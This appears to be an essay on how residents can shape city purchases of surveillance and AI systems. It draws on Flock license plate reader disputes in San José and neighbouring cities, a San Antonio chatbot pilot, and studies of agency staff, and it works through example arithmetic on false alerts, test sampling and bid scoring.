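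Flock built the cameras and the software, but a company spokesperson said in Local News Matters (2026) that customers can control who sees their data. San José could evidently also set how long the data was kept and where the cameras went. The earlier meetings could have covered all three, but it is unclear whether residents raised them. The timing suggests that outside pressure influenced the council more than the meetings did. The council acted during a lawsuit, two weeks after neighbouring Mountain View ended its contract with Flock.

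Opponents have so far had less success in court. On 2 October 2026 a state judge dismissed the nonprofits' lawsuit, following an earlier appeal ruling that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public streets. *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case* (Menconi, 2026) reports that there were more than 500 plate readers by then, up from 474 in March, and that a separate federal case continues. In *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers, Nishar and Crocker, argue that the judge ignored Supreme Court decisions on collecting data about a person over time. The nonprofits have appealed, according to Cedar News' *Civil liberties groups appeal San Jose ALPR court loss* (2026). Unless they win, a later council could lengthen the 30-day limit again.

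### What a buyer can still decide

A city that has bought a finished product usually can't redraft the model overnight, as a charrette would require, because it has neither the code nor the right to change it. It can redraft only the rules for using the product. Products differ, but a typical buyer has roughly these choices:

| Decision | Bought predictive tool | Service built on a general-purpose language model |
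|---|---|---|
| Training data | The vendor has chosen them. The city can ask for retraining on local records. | The model's developer has chosen them. The city can choose the documents the service consults. |
| Target outcome | The product usually fixes it. The city can compare products that predict different things. | The city can't change the model's original training, but it can write instructions on what a good answer contains. |
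| Action | The city can set it. | The city can set it, including whether the service only informs people or also handles their requests. |
| Evaluation | The city can test the tool on local cases if the contract allows. | The city can test the service with residents' own questions. |

The rules for acting on an alert can matter more than the software's accuracy. Suppose a city's cameras read a million plates a day, and 40 of them belong to wanted cars. If the software wrongly matches one plate in 10,000, it will produce about 100 false alerts and 40 correct ones, so 71 per cent of alerts will be wrong. The city can't improve the software, but it can require officers to compare the photograph with the alert before stopping anyone. If this check catches 95 of the 100 false alerts and keeps all the correct ones, only 5 of the remaining 45 will be wrong. Residents could insist on such a rule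 without knowing how the software reads plates.

A general-purpose language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text and can answer questions on almost any subject. A vendor adds instructions, called a prompt, and perhaps a set of local documents, and sells the result to a city as a chatbot. Residents have no influence over the text the model learned from, but the choice of local documents also affects its answers. For example, a chatbot that consults only English-language notices may serve Spanish speakers badly.

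San Antonio, for example, bought a construction chatbot from a company called Hello Lamp Post and put up signs at 40 places along a street where building work affected 120 businesses. When the chatbot gave wrong answers, staff cut off its access to the live web and rewrote the prompt. According to the GSA slides, members of the public who tested it found problems with the translations and the flow of conversation. They also pointed out information that staff hadn't thought to include, such as where to charge an electric car. So the public influenced the chatbot's local information and its evaluation, even though the city had no control over the training data.

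An afternoon of public testing can easily miss a rare mistake. If one answer in 100 is seriously wrong, 50 test questions have about a 60 per cent chance of revealing no serious mistakes. Asking about 300 questions reduces that chance to 5 per cent. The vendor may also replace the underlying model later, which could change answers that residents had already approved. A city could keep the residents' questions and run them again after every update, provided the vendor has to announce updates.

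### Where residents could act in a purchase

Young and colleagues argue that the best time to involve the public is before the purchase formally begins, while the agency is still working out what the problem is. For example, a city worried about traffic might shop for software that counts cars, even though residents are more worried about being hit by a car.

The main example is a set of apps that American states bought to check that home-care workers were visiting their clients. The designers assumed that care takes place inside the home, so the apps could flag a trip to the grocery shop and delay the worker's pay. Disability groups and unions had warned officials about serious harms, but the states consulted the public too late to change the design.

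Residents can also state needs without mentioning technology. Each autumn, 9,000 to 12,000 New Yorkers attend workshops on how to spend part of the city's budget. Some have asked for more public safety but not more policing or surveillance. That request would have been off topic at a meeting about where to put cameras.

The next stage is the tender, the document that tells companies what to offer. A charrette might fit here better than at any other stage of a purchase, because the tender is a specification and staff can redraft it overnight. Residents could require a test on local data, or a period after which the vendor must delete records. Young and colleagues think even this stage is rather late, because the agency has already chosen the system's goal and main functions. This is a reason to hold the first session earlier, although a charrette that ended with a tender could still reject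 the goal.

After the bids arrive, officials score them. Suppose bid A gets 90 points for price and 40 for privacy, while bid B gets 70 and 80. If price counts for 70 per cent of the total, A wins by 75 points to 73. If price counts for 60 per cent, B wins by 74 to 70. Residents could set these weights in public before any company bids. The law may restrict their choice. California, for example, requires agencies to choose from the lowest-priced bids.

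Long Beach, California, gives residents more control through its LB Co-Lab programme, which pays them to work with staff over a long period. The residents define the problem, issue the call for proposals, evaluate the bids and select the vendor. This is the clearest case of residents controlling a purchase. Young and colleagues count it as delegated power, but they give no results to show whether the residents' choices worked better than officials' would have.

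The contract then determines what the city can do when something goes wrong. It could include the explanation and recourse that Goodman wants governments to ask for, notice of updates, and permission for independent tests. A city that owns its model can also have someone else retrain it. Allegheny County held a competition for the work on its programme to support families with young children, but kept ownership of the model.

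Many systems start as trials instead, which may skip the usual privacy checks. Sarah Fox of Carnegie Mellon University, who co-wrote *From Margins to the Table* with Eslami and colleagues (2025), complained that agencies announce pilots and then "you never hear how it goes". She added that they rush to begin trials but not to end them. Residents could ask agencies to set an end date and name a result that would stop the project. Mountain View's council did end its pilot of license plate readers, after what the mayor called significant feedback from residents, according to the City of Mountain View's *City Council Terminates ALPR Contract with Flock Safety* (2026).

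Opponents of a system have an advantage at renewal, because the contract lapses unless the city acts. *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reports that the council of Albany, California, rejected a smaller network from another supplier in September 2026, three days before its Flock contract ran out. San José tightened its rules in March, when its own contract was due to run until June, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026). A public review timed for the June expiry could have considered alternatives to Flock as well as the rules for using it.

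The more a city buys from one vendor, the harder it is to switch to another. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) asked its city council to consider three proposed surveillance programmes together, because Flock was the only vendor for all three and already supplied the city's plate readers. Residents consulted on each programme separately might never have discussed the city's dependence on Flock.

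### Why agencies limit participation

The most detailed evidence from inside an agency comes from *Data and Technology for Equitable Public Administration* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers interviewed 36 employees from ten departments of one large American city in 2021 and 2022. The city's Equity Office, which reviews how fairly departments treat residents, helped recruit people for the first round of interviews and sat in on them. The researchers worried that this might make employees cautious, so they held a second round without the office. The study covers a single city, and employees today may face more pressure from companies selling AI.

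Employees in every department valued residents' views, but said representative information was slow and expensive to collect. The department that manages flood risk had stopped relying only on calls to the city's complaints line after realising that callers tended to speak English, have spare time and trust the city. It began paying residents to collect other people's experiences. A health employee had an idea for neighbourhood centres where people could give their views, but had never mentioned it to colleagues because it might cost too much.

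Oscar Romero, a New York official quoted in *Gear Shift*, replies that "the bar is low" and that even a phone call is better than nothing. He is right, but that doesn't help an agency pay for a charrette. A better reply is that a bad purchase also costs money, and a system is harder to change later. An agency could hold full meetings for systems that affect people's income or liberty and make a few calls about the rest.

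Confidentiality is a more serious concern. One department in the study had published anonymized records of scooter journeys, then removed them after a researcher showed he could identify individual riders. Residents at a charrette could work with totals or invented records instead. Vendors also keep information secret. ShotSpotter, a company that sells gunshot detection, repeatedly refused to explain how it calculated its accuracy, according to Young and colleagues. A city can make disclosure a condition of bidding, although some companies might not bid.

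Outsiders can also judge a product by its results, without access to the company's code. A study cited in *Gear Shift* found that ShotSpotter's alerts had led to more than 40,000 dead-end police deployments in Chicago in 21 months. A dead end doesn't prove that there was no gunshot, but residents could reasonably ask for such a count before their city renews a contract.

Officials also carry the legal responsibility. Housing staff in Zhang's study wanted to consider race when distributing money to prevent displacement, and city lawyers advised them to use low income instead. A vote by residents couldn't have removed the legal risk, but lawyers could explain the limits before a charrette and let residents choose among the lawful options. The council would still sign the contract and be responsible for it.

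Agency staff may not understand the technology that vendors sell. One employee told Zhang and colleagues that most cities can't assess the technology companies pitch to them, and another said that vendors "capture the imagination" of elected officials. Agencies sometimes doubt that the public understands the technology, but it is harder to justify excluding residents for lack of expertise if staff lack it too. Both groups seem to need an adviser who is independent of vendors.

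*Gear Shift* came out of a two-day workshop of activists, officials and researchers in New York in October 2024, followed by online discussions. It identifies four barriers: agencies undervalue the public's knowledge, agencies lack time and money, residents lack them too, and many residents don't trust the process. These findings are the opinions of people with relevant experience, so we can't tell from them how common each barrier is.

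Several people at the workshop objected to the whole idea. They thought consultation gives agencies permission to buy what they have already decided to buy, and that officials would count attendance as approval. They had seen this happen with local surveillance laws, based on an ACLU model, that require agencies to seek residents' views and the council's approval. More than a dozen large American cities have passed such laws. Supporters reply that the laws have greatly slowed the purchase of new systems in some cities.

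Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, found a related problem in 22 documents about public systems in Allegheny County, Detroit and Oakland. They argue that official records are more likely to include input that fits a category, such as attendance figures and coded comments, and leave out demands not to use a system at all. They chose the three cases to illustrate different forms of the problem, so the study doesn't show how often it occurs. Their argument is still a good reason not to treat San José's published comments as proof of influence. The problem would also affect Mushkani's participation ledger, which links each contribution to a change in the system, because a refusal that the city ignores produces no change to link to.

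San Diego gives some support to both sides. It shut down a network of camera-equipped streetlights in 2020 after protests, then passed a surveillance law and created a privacy advisory board. In 2024 it turned the network back on and added licence plate readers. "The community consensus is that nobody is listening," said Lilly Irani, who helped organise opposition to the network. In November 2026 the council voted unanimously to end its contract with Flock, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). Several members had changed their minds around the time it emerged that a police officer may have used the cameras to track a domestic violence victim.
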